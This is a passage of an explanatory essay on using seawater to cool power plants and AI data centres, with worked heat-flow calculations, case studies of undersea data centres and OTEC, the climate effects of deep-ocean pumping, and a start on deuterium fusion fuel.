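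Few server racks used to produce as much heat as racks for AI do now. Chamayou's *Thermal contradictions of electronic capital* collects industry figures that put a standard rack at 3 to 5 kW and racks for AI at 20 to 50 kW, with some above 100 kW. Cooling them with stronger fans is expensive because a fan's power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so doubling the airflow takes about eight times as much electricity.

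Water also draws heat out of metal faster than air does. Heat passes from a surface into a fluid at a rate of hAΔT, where A is the area, ΔT is the temperature difference and h depends on the fluid and how fast it moves. Typical values of h are around 50 watts per square metre per degree for air from a fan and 2,000 or more for flowing water. With a ΔT of 10 degrees, shedding 1 MW takes about 2,000 square metres of metal in air but only 50 in water, so a water-cooled heat exchanger can be much smaller.

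The water's temperature also matters. Heat flows by itself only from warm to cold, so when the outside air is warmer than the coolant needs to be, a data centre has to run large refrigeration machines called chillers. These can use most of the cooling electricity in a conventional data centre. The seawater that cools an undersea data centre near Shanghai averages 15 °C, according to *Karada yer kalmayınca dev sistemi okyanusa indirdiler*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. Heat flows into water that cold without a chiller, so cooling takes power only for the pumps. Cooler chips also waste less current, fail less often and can run at full speed. The sea's advantage would shrink if chips could tolerate warmer coolant, because outside air could then cool them without a chiller too.

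Colder cooling water raises the limit on a power station's efficiency, 1 − T_C/T_H, where T_C and T_H are the temperatures of the cooling water and the steam in kelvin. For steam at 560 kelvin, typical of a nuclear plant, the limit is 46% with cooling at 30 °C and 49% at 15 °C. The colder water could yield up to 6% more electricity from the same fuel.

### How much water a plant needs

In once-through cooling, a plant draws in water, passes it over hot equipment once and returns it warmer. The flow it needs, in cubic metres per second, is

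V = P/(ρcΔT)

P is the heat to remove, in watts, and ΔT is how much the water warms. ρ is the density of seawater, about 1,025 kilograms per cubic metre, and c is its heat capacity, about 4,000 joules per kilogram per degree. For 1 GW of heat and a rise of 10 degrees, V is 10⁹/(4.1 × 10⁶ × 10), or about 24 cubic metres a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. Lifting this much water by 10 metres takes about 3 MW with ordinary pumps, or 0.3% of the heat it removes.

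The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 had about 946 MW of IT power, according to the research group Epoch AI. Adding 15% for cooling and other equipment brings its heat output to 1.1 GW. A nuclear plant supplying that electricity at one-third efficiency would shed another 2.2 GW of heat, so most of the cooling water would go to the plant.

The table gives the flow for two temperature rises. The second figure also shows the total amount of seawater a discharge has to mix with before it is only 2 degrees warmer than its surroundings.

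| Source of heat | Heat | Flow at a 10-degree rise (cubic metres per second) | Flow at a 2-degree rise (cubic metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI data centre | 1.1 GW | 27 | 130 |
| Nuclear reactor producing 900 MW of electricity | 1.8 GW | 44 | 220 |
| Six such reactors | 10.8 GW | 260 | 1,300 |
| Industry releasing a twentieth of today's waste heat | 1 TW | 24,000 | 120,000 |

The flow in the last row, at a 10-degree rise, is greater than that of the Mississippi.

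### Coastal power stations

The formula gives roughly the right temperature rise for real plants. California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant draws about 2.5 billion US gallons of seawater a day, or 110 cubic metres a second. Its two reactors reject roughly 4.6 GW of heat, so the water should return about 10 degrees warmer. The actual rise is about 11 degrees.

The US Clean Water Act treats heat as a pollutant. State permits limit it, although an operator can get a looser limit by showing that local fish, shellfish and wildlife will still thrive. California's rules for new coastal plants allow discharges up to 20 °F (11 °C) warmer than the sea. For at least half of each tidal cycle, the excess at the surface must fall to 4 °F (about 2 °C) within 1,000 feet (300 metres) of the outlet. The European Union has no single temperature limit for discharges into the sea, so national authorities set limits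 in each plant's permit.

Even a permitted discharge can change a coast considerably. David Schiel, John Steinbeck and Michael Foster studied about 2 kilometres of rocky shore near Diablo Canyon's outlet, where the discharge had warmed the water by 3.5 degrees for ten years. In a 2004 paper they reported significant changes in 150 species of algae and invertebrates, compared with nearby unheated areas. The heat affected a few kelps and red algae that provide habitat for many other species, and the rest of the community changed with them. The researchers had also expected warm-water species from further south to move in, but found no trend in that direction.

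Intake screens trap fish, and many of the eggs and larvae small enough to pass through them die inside the plant. A plant can reduce this harm by drawing less water, but the same amount of heat then makes the discharged water hotter.

Sea life can also shut down a plant. On 11 August 2025, jellyfish clogged the filters at the seawater pumps of Gravelines in northern France, the largest nuclear plant in western Europe, and four of its six reactors shut down automatically. The last of them took about ten days to return to the grid (Cakirtekin, 2026, *Jellyfish influx forces shutdown of 3 nuclear reactors in northern France*). The plant's owner, EDF, then spent several hundred thousand euros on cameras and a small fleet of fishing boats, according to *Van bizarrabb Paksnál* (2026) on the Hungarian news site 444, which cites Politico.

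A year later the jellyfish came back. The boats coped for a few days, but then the swarm became too dense. Three reactors stopped and a fourth dropped to half power, which took 3.2 GW off the grid (Farhat, 2026, *Jellyfish swarms knock out 3.2 gigawatts of French nuclear power*). Later that month, more than 200 tonnes of jellyfish appeared near the plant. Two reactors had to stop even though seven boats were fishing around the clock, according to *Спряха два реактора на френска атомна централа заради медузи*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Warmer seas and overfishing are possible causes of the swarms, but EDF said it was too early to explain the second swarm.

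Warm seawater can shut a plant down even when its filters are clear. In August 2012, one reactor at Millstone in Connecticut stopped for more than a week because the water of Long Island Sound had warmed past the plant's safety limit of 75 °F (24 °C). The sea is still a steadier coolant than a river, because a coastal plant never runs short of water. River plants have to cut output when the water runs low or grows too warm for fish. On one Sunday in August 2026, heat and drought had put 15.6% of France's nuclear capacity out of use, Cakirtekin reports.

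### Computers cooled by seawater

Google's data centre in Hamina, Finland, stands on land and cools its servers with cold seawater (Fortune, 2020). It has the same basic layout as a coastal power station, and technicians can walk in to repair the machines, which they can't do at an underwater data centre.

Microsoft began *Project Natick*, its trial of servers on the seabed, in 2013. In 2018 the company sank a sealed steel vessel with 855 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands, using plumbing like a submarine's to pass their heat to the sea. Microsoft raised the vessel in July 2020, after two years in which nobody had touched the machines. Six servers (0.7%) had failed, compared with 8 of the 135 (5.9%) in a control group on land, according to ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial*. The failure rate underwater was about an eighth of the rate on land.

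The sea may have contributed little to this. Microsoft lists the main causes of failure on land as oxygen, humidity, changing temperatures and people bumping into equipment. A sealed room on land could avoid most of these, and Microsoft thinks the findings could be useful there. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* reports that the company has since ended the project, and that its head of cloud operations, Noelle Walsh, said it is not building subsea data centres anywhere. She also said the experiment had worked. The experts ITPro spoke to considered it impractical as a business.

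The Chinese company HiCloud has gone further, placing its first cabins off Hainan, in China's tropical south, in 2022 and starting commercial operation in 2023. Each cabin lies 35 metres down and holds up to 500 servers, according to MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. SlashGear's *China's Underwater Data Center Is Doing A Lot More Than Just Computing* reports that the site was running large AI workloads by early 2026. But HiCloud once planned 100 cabins, and *Phát hiện trung tâm dữ liệu 240 triệu USD dưới đáy biển*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha, counts only three off Hainan.

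HiCloud's second site, about 10 kilometres off Shanghai, began full operation in May 2026. Its servers sit 10 metres below the surface, next to wind turbines that supply more than 95% of their electricity. Pumps send seawater through a heat exchanger with copper pipes. The project cost 1.6 billion yuan ($228 million), according to offshoreWIND.biz's *China Puts ‘World’s First’ Offshore Wind-Powered Underwater Data Centre into Operation* (2026).

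Reports disagree about the Shanghai site's size. Several give 24 MW, but China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) calls this the planned capacity, and Sözcü says only a 2.3 MW first phase is running. The flow formula supports the smaller figure. Báo Mới's Vietnamese article *Trung Quốc thử nghiệm trung tâm dữ liệu dưới biển* cites the project's environmental assessment, according to which the site can discharge 150 litres of water a second, about 5 degrees warmer than it came in. This flow carries away about 3 MW of heat. A 24 MW site would need around 1,200 litres a second for the same temperature rise.

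Floating data centres are at an earlier stage. Panthalassa, a company in Oregon, builds steel vessels 52 metres long that float upright in the open ocean. Waves push water up a pipe into a pressurised reservoir, and the water then runs down through a turbine. The electricity powers AI chips on board, the sea cools them, and satellites carry the results to land. Because the waves' energy would have turned into heat anyway, the vessel adds almost no heat to the planet.

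In December 2026, Panthalassa's Ocean 3 was undergoing final checks before going to sea, according to Hindustan Times' *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around*. The vessel should generate about 30 kW, less than many single AI racks use. Matching the largest data centre on land would take more than 30,000 such vessels, or nearly 5,000 of the 200 kW model that Panthalassa plans for 2027.

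Investors have valued the company at $1.95 billion, but wave power has a poor record. Two other developers, AW-Energy and AquaHarmonics, went bankrupt or closed in 2025, Latitude Media reports. Aikido Technologies, which combines floating wind turbines with computing, has similar plans, according to ITPro's *‘Panthalassa has opened the ocean frontier’*.

| Project | Size | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
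| Microsoft, Orkney | 855 servers | Raised in 2020, project since closed |
| HiCloud, Hainan | 3 cabins | Operating |
| HiCloud, Shanghai | 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned | Operating since May 2026 |
| Panthalassa, Ocean 3 | 30 kW | Final checks in December 2026 |
| Aikido, off Norway | 100 kW | Due by the end of 2026 |
| Aikido, off the UK | 15 to 18 MW | Planned for 2028 |

Knapp (2026), in *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source*, reports an agreement for a larger undersea centre of 500 MW. It would need about 24 cubic metres of water a second if the water warmed by 5 degrees, as at Shanghai. The Chinese news site TMTPost reports in *广东：支持珠江口西岸都市圈地区探索海底数据中心建设* that the government of Guangdong, a province in southern China, published a computing plan in November 2026 that supports exploring undersea data centres.

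### How much electricity seawater saves

The Shanghai site's developers say it uses 22.8% less electricity than a conventional data centre. Li Zhen, a professor at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that cooling takes about a third of the electricity in a conventional centre but only a tenth in an undersea one. At those rates, running 1 MW of servers would take 1.5 MW in total in a conventional centre and 1.1 MW in an undersea one, a saving of 26%, so the developers' figure is plausible.

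The size of the saving depends on what the site is compared with, though. Engineers measure overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a data centre uses divided by the power that reaches its computers. The Shanghai site's PUE is about 1.15, so a saving of 22.8% implies that the conventional centre has a PUE of 1.49, which is fairly wasteful. The Shanghai site saves no electricity compared with Google's average data centre, which the company reports has a PUE of about 1.1. Nearly all of Google's data centres are on land, and many are cooled partly by evaporating water.

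Cooling data centres with seawater saves fresh water. HiCloud's project manager, Chen Xiyi, says in Báo Mới that a 2.3 MW centre on land needs about 40,000 tonnes of water a year for cooling. Evaporating that much water would carry away about 3 MW of heat, so the figure is about right for a centre that relies on evaporation.

Li estimates that putting all of China's data centres under water would save about 50 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a fifth of what they use. That is an average of 5.7 GW, or 0.03% of world energy use. Savings of this kind would delay planetary overheating only slightly. If an industry's power use grows by 15% a year, a one-time cut of 22.8% postpones any given level of waste heat by less than two years, and only if operators don't use the saved electricity to run more chips.

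### Where the heat goes

Water that leaves a plant 10 degrees warmer than the sea is about 0.2% less dense, so it rises and spreads over the surface. There it loses heat through evaporation, through contact with cooler air and by infrared radiation. Engineers who design cooling ponds combine the three into one coefficient, K, which is typically about 40 watts per square metre for each degree that the water is warmer than normal. A warm layer of depth d loses 63% of its extra heat in a time

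t = ρcd/K

A layer one metre deep takes a little over a day, and one five metres deep takes six days. If waves and wind stir the heat through a mixed layer 50 metres deep, it takes about two months, and a layer 100 metres deep takes about four months.

Less than 2% of the heat would reach the deep ocean. In the two-layer model, the surface passes about 0.7 watts per square metre to deep water for each degree of extra warmth, compared with the 40 that a warm patch passes to the air. This estimate is rough because 0.7 is a global average. Surface water does sink to great depths in a few cold regions, but warming it would make it lighter and less likely to sink.

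Heat from submerged servers also soon reaches the surface. The Shanghai and Hainan centres lie 10 and 35 metres down, and Microsoft's vessel was at about 36 metres, all within the usual range of the mixed layer.

Heat in the air still has to leave the planet. A single plant can rely on winds to bring cooler air over the bay it warms, but when the whole world warms, the air warms along with the sea. The mixed layer, land and air together shed only about 1.1 watts per square metre to space for each degree of warming, rather than 40.

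Inland cooling towers and coastal outlet pipes both release heat into this combined store of sea, land and air, so moving industry to the coast would lengthen the ocean's delay by a few months at most. To put much more of its heat into deep water, industry would have to pump that water through its plants or up to the surface.

### Limits on crowding plants together

The sea passes an extra 40 watts per square metre to the air for each degree it warms, so releasing 1 GW of heat from a plant takes 25 square kilometres of water one degree warmer than normal. For 1 TW, the area is 25,000 square kilometres, about the size of Sicily. Plants spaced more closely than this will warm the water by more than one degree, and currents may carry one plant's discharge into the next one's intake.

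The same loop occurred in early computers. Chamayou recounts that around 1950, engineers in Philadelphia tested the UNIVAC, which gave off 120 kW of heat, in a building without air conditioning. Fans blew air through the machine and back into the same room, and the test area reached 38 to 48 °C.

For a plant by the sea, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share f of the intake water is the plant's own discharge and the rest is fresh seawater. If the plant warms the water by ΔT, its intake will be warmer than the sea by

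fΔT/(1 − f)

If a plant heats its cooling water by 10 degrees, recirculating a tenth of that water warms the intake by 1.1 degrees, which has little effect. Recirculating half warms the intake by 10 degrees, enough to push most plants past their limits in summer. Engineers avoid this by drawing water from farther offshore or deeper and by placing the outlet where currents carry the plume away, but crowded coasts run out of suitable sites.

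The effects on wildlife also accumulate. HiCloud says the water within 2 metres of the heat exchanger warmed by less than 1 degree in its sea trial, though according to Báo Mới the company has not made clear when it ran the trial. Scientific American reports that water a few metres downstream of Microsoft's vessel warmed by a few thousandths of a degree at most. These results are reassuring for a few megawatts, but it is hard to infer from them what a gigawatt would do. Stephen Watson of Plymouth Marine Laboratory warns in Báo Mới that the heat could change the behaviour or biology of nearby species, especially those that cannot move away. Warmer water also holds less oxygen, and the danger would be greatest during a marine heatwave, when animals are already close to their limits.

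Salt in seawater corrodes most metals, so heat exchangers need copper alloys or titanium. Barnacles and mussels settle in pipes and narrow them, and even a thin film of microbes on a heat exchanger slows the flow of heat. On land, crews can clean or replace the parts, but under water a repair may mean lifting an entire module to the surface, as MERICS points out. Given Microsoft's low failure rate, operators might be able to leave broken servers in place until the whole vessel comes up, but this doesn't help when a seal or pump fails. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Underwater data center linked to offshore wind farm off Shanghai coast* cites a South China Morning Post report that the technology was still at a very early stage and that HiCloud's Hainan project faced a lack of standards, difficult maintenance and doubts about its economics.

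Permits may slow construction more than any of this. Blake (2026) reports in *AI firms want to build underwater data centers* that plans for underwater data centres in Maine and Alaska have met opposition because they could harm endangered whales. Panthalassa avoids some of the permitting because its vessels have no anchors or cables. Drifting far from shore also gives each vessel new seawater to cool it and keeps its heat away from the others, but a broken pump may be hundreds of kilometres from the nearest port.

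## Pumping up deep water to cool industry on a planetary scale

Pumps could put industry's heat into the deep ocean, which ordinary coastal outlets cannot do. But even spreading the heat through the entire ocean would delay 12 degrees of warming by only about five years if industry doubled every year, and by about 75 years if it grew 2% a year. The surface would also no longer cool quickly after industry shut down, because the deep water would be hot too.

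### How much water it would take

Seawater about a kilometre down is roughly 4 °C almost everywhere. A plant that warmed it by 10 degrees would discharge it at 14 °C. In the tropics, where the surface is 25 to 30 °C, the discharge would still be colder and denser than the water around it, so it would sink and take the heat with it. Near the poles it would float and warm the air. A plant could use less water by heating it more, but above a rise of about 20 degrees the discharge would start to float in the tropics too.

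Suppose that industry releases 10 PW, which is 500 times present energy use and more than enough to cause 12 degrees of warming eventually. By the formula used for coastal plants, removing that heat with water that warms by 10 degrees would take about 240 million cubic metres a second. In the simulations in *Environmental impacts from the widespread implementation of ocean thermal energy conversion* (Nickoloff, Olim and colleagues, 2025), the Atlantic overturning circulation never carries more than about 23 million cubic metres a second, so the pumps would have to move more than ten times as much. A pipe 10 metres wide carries 314 cubic metres a second at a flow speed of 4 metres a second, so the industry would need about 780,000 such pipes, each a kilometre long.

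Pumping power would not be the main obstacle. Water in a submerged pipe is barely denser than the water outside it, so the pumps work mostly against friction. If they used power equal to 0.3% of the heat they removed, as in the coastal example, they would need 30 TW. That is 50% more than the world uses today, but a small fraction of what an industry of this size would use.

The supply of cold water is more of a problem. Baird (2024), in *Global warming, a global energy resource*, puts the volume of the deep ocean at 890 million cubic kilometres. At 240 million cubic metres a second, all of it would pass through the plants in about 115 years, and a second pass would start with water 10 degrees warmer. If the industry kept growing after it reached 10 PW, the cold water would last about 60 more years at 2% annual growth, 19 years at 15% and 6 years if the industry doubled every year.

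### Limits on power from cold water

Engineers have also studied using cold deep water to generate electricity. In ocean thermal energy conversion (OTEC), warm surface water boils a fluid such as ammonia, the vapour drives a turbine, and cold water from about a kilometre down condenses the vapour. The electricity adds almost no heat to the planet because it comes from heat already in the sea. *An assessment of ocean thermal energy conversion resources and climate change mitigation potential* (Nickoloff, Olim and colleagues, 2025) reports only two operating land-based plants, a 50 kW plant in Japan and a 105 kW plant in Hawaii.

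OTEC needs a lot of water because the temperature difference is small. About 3% of the heat becomes electricity, so a plant that produces 10 TW would move more than 300 TW of heat out of the surface water. Nickoloff and colleagues calculate the net power of a plant as

P = Vρcε(9ΔT²/80T − 9/200)

V is the flow of deep water, ρ and c are the density and heat capacity of seawater, and ε is the efficiency of the turbine and generator, 0.75. T is the temperature of the surface water in kelvin, and ΔT is the difference between surface and deep water. The last term is the power the pumps consume. With a flow of 314 cubic metres a second, a difference of 20 degrees gives about 100 MW, and 18 degrees gives 74 MW. At 11 degrees the pumps use everything the turbine produces.

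Pumping reduces the temperature difference between surface and deep water, because it cools the surface and warms the water below. Early theoretical estimates of the world's ocean thermal energy conversion (OTEC) resource ignored this effect and ran as high as 1,000 TW. Gérard Nihous included it in *An Order-of-Magnitude Estimate of Ocean Thermal Energy Conversion Resources* (2005) and got at most about 3 TW. At that power, the plants would draw deep water about as fast as it naturally wells up.

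Nihous modeled the ocean as a single column of water, with no currents to bring in warm or cold water from elsewhere. *Estimates of global Ocean Thermal Energy Conversion (OTEC) resources using an ocean general circulation model* (Rajagopalan and Nihous, 2013) used a three-dimensional ocean and found a maximum of about 30 TW, although at that level the tropics cooled and higher latitudes warmed. It considered about 7 TW possible with little effect on ocean temperatures. Later work lowered the maximum to 14 TW, and *An Evaluation of the Large-Scale Implementation of Ocean Thermal Energy Conversion (OTEC)* (2018), which included a simple atmosphere, lowered it to between 8 and 10 TW.

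Nickoloff and colleagues asked how long the ocean could sustain each level of power. They used a University of Victoria climate model and kept adding power plants until no suitable water was left.

| Power drawn | Years until output collapses, climate of 2000 | Years until output collapses, hot climate of 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 TW | Nearly 1,000 | 180 |
| 15 TW | 150 | 70 |
| 20 TW | 50 | 35 |

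After a collapse, output settled at about 1.3 TW. Output below 9.6 TW in the cooler climate, or below 4.9 TW in the hotter one, lasted for the full 10,000 years of the simulation. OTEC could therefore sustain at most half of present energy use, and less in a world that had already overheated. It could not power an industry large enough to threaten the climate.

These results also suggest that the ocean could not cool a 10 PW industry for long. The 15 TW case needed up to 150,000 plants, which together would pump about 47 million cubic metres a second. Cooling 10 PW would take five times that flow, and each cubic metre would carry more heat downward.

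### What happens to the climate

Several groups have simulated large-scale pumping as a way to counter greenhouse warming. In nearly all of these simulations, the surface cools at first, but the cooling does not last.

*Climate engineering by artificial ocean upwelling* (Oschlies, Pahlow and colleagues, 2010) simulated pumps that lift nutrient-rich water to feed plankton, which take up carbon dioxide as they grow. Under the most optimistic assumptions, the pumps removed about 0.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year from the air, around 9% of current emissions. About 80% of that carbon was stored on land, because the cold water cooled the air and, as a result, soils gave off less carbon dioxide. *Direct cooling effect of artificial upwelling dominates over its marine carbon dioxide removal potential* (Jürchott, Oschlies and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that upwelling would affect temperature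 mainly through the cold water itself.

When the simulated pumps stopped, temperature and carbon dioxide rose quickly, to somewhat higher levels than if the pumps had never run. GEOMAR's *CO2 reduction by artificial ocean upwelling* reports Andreas Oschlies's conclusion that the pumps must never stop, because a cooler surface radiates less heat to space. With the feedback parameter used here, each degree of surface cooling makes the planet retain an extra 1.1 watts per square metre, or 0.6 PW. The ocean stores this heat and later returns it.

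The rebound can be small. In the simulations by Nickoloff and colleagues, mixing by OTEC plants that produced 10 TW kept the air about 0.9 degrees cooler in 2100 than it would have been without it. When they shut down all the plants in 2100 and counted only the effect of the mixing, the sea surface warmed to at most 0.02 degrees above the comparison run by 2500. But their model leaves out changes in clouds, which mattered most in a study of much stronger mixing.

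That study, *Atmospheric consequences of disruption of the ocean thermocline* (Kwiatkowski, Ricke and Caldeira, 2015), used a full climate model, the Community Earth System Model. It greatly increased vertical mixing in the top kilometre of the whole ocean rather than simulating individual pipes. Caldeira had expected this to cool Earth for many centuries, according to Carnegie Science's *Ocean pipes “not cool,” would end up warming climate*. The first effect was strong cooling, which reached 11 degrees in the global average in simulations described in *Mitigating Climate Change with Ocean Pipes* (Kwiatkowski, Caldeira and Ricke, 2014).

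After about 50 years, however, the planet became warmer than it would have been without the mixing. By year 60 the difference was up to 1.2 degrees, and the climate was heading for a final warming of 8.6 to 8.8 degrees. Carnegie Science explains the reversal as follows:

1. The cold sea chills the air above it. This air is dense and sinks, so fewer clouds form over the ocean.
2. Warmer water from below melts sea ice.
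3. With less cloud and ice to reflect sunlight, the planet absorbs more of it.

The extra heating was about 15.7 watts per square metre. Over the whole planet this is 8 PW, almost as much as the heat from the industry the pumps would cool.

Kwiatkowski, Ricke and Caldeira acknowledge that real pumps would have a weaker effect than their simulation. According to Baird, they set the mixing rate at 60 square centimetres a second. At that rate, heat spreads through the top kilometre in about five years. Pumps moving 240 million cubic metres a second would take nearly 50 years to replace the water in that layer, so the simulated mixing was roughly nine times as strong. If the extra heating shrank in proportion, it would still be about 0.9 PW, or 45 times present energy use. The true figure could be quite different, because clouds may not respond in proportion and an industry's pumps would probably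 be concentrated in the tropics.

### Moving the heat without the water

Jim Baird, who has promoted ocean thermal power for decades, proposes to send heat down by circulating a fluid instead of pumping up deep water. In his design, which he calls thermodynamic geoengineering, warm surface water boils the fluid, and the vapour travels down a long pipe to a turbine and a condenser about a kilometre below. Baird expects this to convert 7.6% of the heat into work, compared with about 3.6% at best for ordinary OTEC.

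The plan calls for 31,000 plants of 1 GW each. They would take about 408 TW of heat from the surface, roughly the planet's average energy imbalance in the two decades to 2016, and turn 31 TW of it into electricity. Baird assumes that heat rises by 1 centimetre a day in deep water and 1 metre a day in the mixed layer, so the remaining heat would return to the surface after 226 years and the plants could use it again. He expects all of the original heat to have become work after 13 passes, over about 3,000 years.

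Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* presents the same 13 passes as an alternative to fission and fusion, which add heat of their own. But an industry growing by 15% a year from today's 20 TW would need more than 31 TW within three years.

Baird's numbers have several problems even at that scale:

- Nearly all of the 31 TW would become heat again wherever people used the electricity, usually at the surface.
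- If each pass converts 7.6% of the remaining heat, 13 passes leave 36% of it unconverted.
- Heat that spreads by diffusion does not rise at a fixed speed. Some would return within decades and some only after much more than 226 years.
- The plants would warm the cold water on which they depend. In 226 years they would send down enough heat to warm the whole ocean by half a degree, or the water between 500 and 1,500 metres by nearly 2 degrees. Baird gives only 0.0005 degrees for the whole ocean, a figure based on the heat needed to cool the air by 2 degrees.

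Caldeira raised the cloud problem in a 2023 mailing-list discussion, though he added that his simulation might not represent other schemes. Baird replied that such violent mixing would release dissolved carbon dioxide, like shaking a bottle of pop, and that his own system moves no water. His reply is fair on the strength of the mixing and on carbon, but it doesn't address the clouds. They thinned because the sea surface was cold, and Baird's plants are also meant to cool the surface.

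GESAMP, a group of scientists that advises the United Nations on the marine environment, also assessed the idea. Baird quotes the group in *HPAC meeting with Chris Vivian on Ocean CDR* as expecting large-scale use to have temporary and regionally uneven effects, and to risk rapid warming if it stopped. Baird rejects this assessment too, but the simulations by Oschlies, Kwiatkowski and their colleagues all point to the same risk for pumped water, and a system that stores heat at the same depth would probably share it.

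### Effects on the chemistry of the sea

Deep water contains more nutrients and carbon dioxide than surface water. In the simulations by Nickoloff and colleagues, OTEC raised nitrate and phosphate near the surface and lowered them between 500 and 3,000 metres. Plankton grew faster where the OTEC plants operated. Oxygen increased in the top 600 metres and decreased between 600 and 1,900 metres, but the ocean's existing low-oxygen zones hardly changed. These results are for 3 to 15 TW of power, so they are weak evidence about a flow five times as large.

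David Koweek, chief scientist of the research group Ocean Visions, compares upwelling to "running on a treadmill" in Mongabay's *Marine artificial upwelling problematic climate solution slow to advance* (2025). He says deep water holds about as much carbon dioxide as the plankton it feeds could capture.

Industrial cooling would probably add carbon dioxide to the air on balance, because the plants would heat the water they pumped and warm water holds less gas than cold water. Deep water contains very roughly 2.5 grams more dissolved carbon per cubic metre than surface water. A flow of 240 million cubic metres a second would bring up about 19 billion tonnes of extra carbon a year, nearly twice what the world now emits. Plankton would take up part of it, and more would sink again with the discharge. But if only a quarter escaped, pumping would add about half as much carbon dioxide to the air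 as people do today. Keeping the water in sealed pipes until it sank would avoid most of this.

### If pumps stirred the whole ocean

Pumps that spread industry's heat evenly through the entire ocean would give the longest delay. The ocean, which is not normally well mixed, would then behave like a single well-stirred tank with a heat capacity of about 350 watt-years per degree for each square metre of Earth's surface. Putting this value into the delay formula gives the following results, again starting from 20 TW.

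| Growth of waste heat | Delay without pumps (years) | Delay with the whole ocean (years) | Years until the surface warms by 12 degrees | Industry's power by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 24 | 99 | 390 | 49 PW |
| 15% a year | 6.5 | 26 | 65 | 330 PW |
| Doubling every two years | 4.0 | 14 | 30 | 750 PW |
| Doubling every year | 2.7 | 7.8 | 16 | 1,500 PW |

If the industry doubled every year, pumps would give it about 40 times as much cooling water but would delay the limit only from 11 years to 16, because a few more doublings would use up the additional capacity.

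The table assumes that pumps spread only the added heat and leave the natural temperature difference between warm and cold water in place. Real pumping would also bring up cold water. The sea averages about 3.5 °C and its surface about 18 °C, so mixing it completely would at first cool the surface by more than 14 degrees, which would be disastrous for farming. Industry would then have to replace that lost warmth before the surface became hotter than it was originally. This would add about 15 years at 2% growth, but only about one year if industry doubled yearly.

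No plausible set of pumps could reach even the figures in the table. To keep up with an industry that doubled every year, they would have to turn over the whole ocean in less than a year and a half. That requires pumping about 30 billion cubic metres a second, more than 1,000 times the flow of the Atlantic overturning. At 2% annual growth, the pumps would have about 50 years to turn the ocean over, but they would still need nearly 40 times the Atlantic flow.

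Using the whole ocean as a thermal buffer would also raise sea level. Seawater expands as it warms, adding about 0.6 metres for each degree, so warming the whole ocean by 12 degrees would add about 7 metres through expansion alone. Warm deep water would also melt the ice shelves around Antarctica from below, which would let the ice behind them flow into the sea faster.

The greatest drawback would come after a shutdown. Without pumps, a world that had reached 12 degrees of warming through yearly doubling would fall below 2 degrees within eight years of shutting down its industry. A fully stirred ocean would take more than 200 years to lose half of its warming. If the pumps were stopped too, the surface could cool separately from the water below. In the two-layer model, surface warming would fall to between 4 and 5 degrees within about a decade, then stay near that level for centuries as the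 deep ocean slowly released its heat.

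## Deuterium from seawater as fusion fuel

The sea holds enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to supply the world's present energy use for about 25 billion years. Nobody can yet run a power plant on it. If fusion power becomes practical, a growing machine industry would make Earth too hot for people long before it ran short of fuel. Fusing the deuterium in one cubic metre of seawater could release enough heat to require about 280,000 cubic metres of cooling water.

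### The reactions

Atomic nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed. Even the easiest fusion reaction needs a temperature of roughly 100 to 150 million °C, according to *The race to unlock near-limitless fusion energy* in The New Indian Express. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, in which electrons have separated from their nuclei.

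The four relevant reactions involve deuterium (hydrogen with one neutron), tritium (hydrogen with two neutrons) and helium-3 (a light form of helium with one neutron). The table gives the energy per reaction in millions of electronvolts (MeV). Fusing deuterium with tritium releases some four million times as much energy as burning a carbon atom, which releases about 4 electronvolts.

| Fuel | Products | Energy (MeV) |
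|---|---|---|
| Deuterium and tritium | Helium-4 and a neutron | 17.6 |
| Deuterium and deuterium, about half the time | Tritium and a proton | 4.0 |
| Deuterium and deuterium, the other half | Helium-3 and a neutron | 3.3 |
| Deuterium and helium-3 | Helium-4 and a proton | 18.3 |

Most planned fusion power plants would fuse deuterium with tritium. At the planned operating temperatures, deuterium fuses with tritium about a hundred times as readily as it does with itself.

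The difficulty is the supply of tritium, which is scarce in nature because it is radioactive, with a half-life of 12.3 years. The business site Inc. Russia puts the world's stock at about 40 kg and the price at about $30,000 a gram. The international ITER project estimates that a plant producing 1 GW of electricity would burn 250 kg of fuel a year. About 150 kg of that would be tritium, so one plant could use up the world's stock in about three months.

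A plant would therefore have to make its own tritium from lithium. Each deuterium–tritium reaction releases a neutron, which leaves the plasma and enters a surrounding blanket that contains lithium. When the neutron strikes a lithium-6 nucleus, it splits the nucleus into tritium and helium-4 and releases another 4.8 MeV. One neutron makes one tritium atom, which replaces the one that fused, but the reactor's structure absorbs some neutrons. Designers plan to make up the loss with beryllium or lead, whose nuclei can give off two neutrons when a fast one hits them. Lithium-7, about 92% of natural lithium, also yields tritium, but only with fast neutrons, and the reaction absorbs 2.5 MeV.

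### Where fusion power stands in late 2026

Researchers have run all of these reactions, but only deuterium–tritium fuel has released more energy than the experiment put into it. Only the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California has done this. It aims 192 laser beams at a target that holds a small fuel capsule, and X-rays from the heated target crush the capsule until the fuel fuses. In April 2025, 2.08 million joules of laser light produced 8.6 million joules of fusion energy, a gain of about four. The previous record, from February 2024, was 5.2 million joules, according to the laboratory's annual report (LLNL (2026)).

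The gain is calculated using only the laser energy that reaches the target, but the lasers draw roughly 300 million joules from the grid for each shot. The 8.6 million joules released by fusion is only 2.4 kilowatt-hours. A plant releasing 1 GW of heat would need about 116 such shots every second, whereas NIF took three and a half years to achieve its first eleven ignitions.

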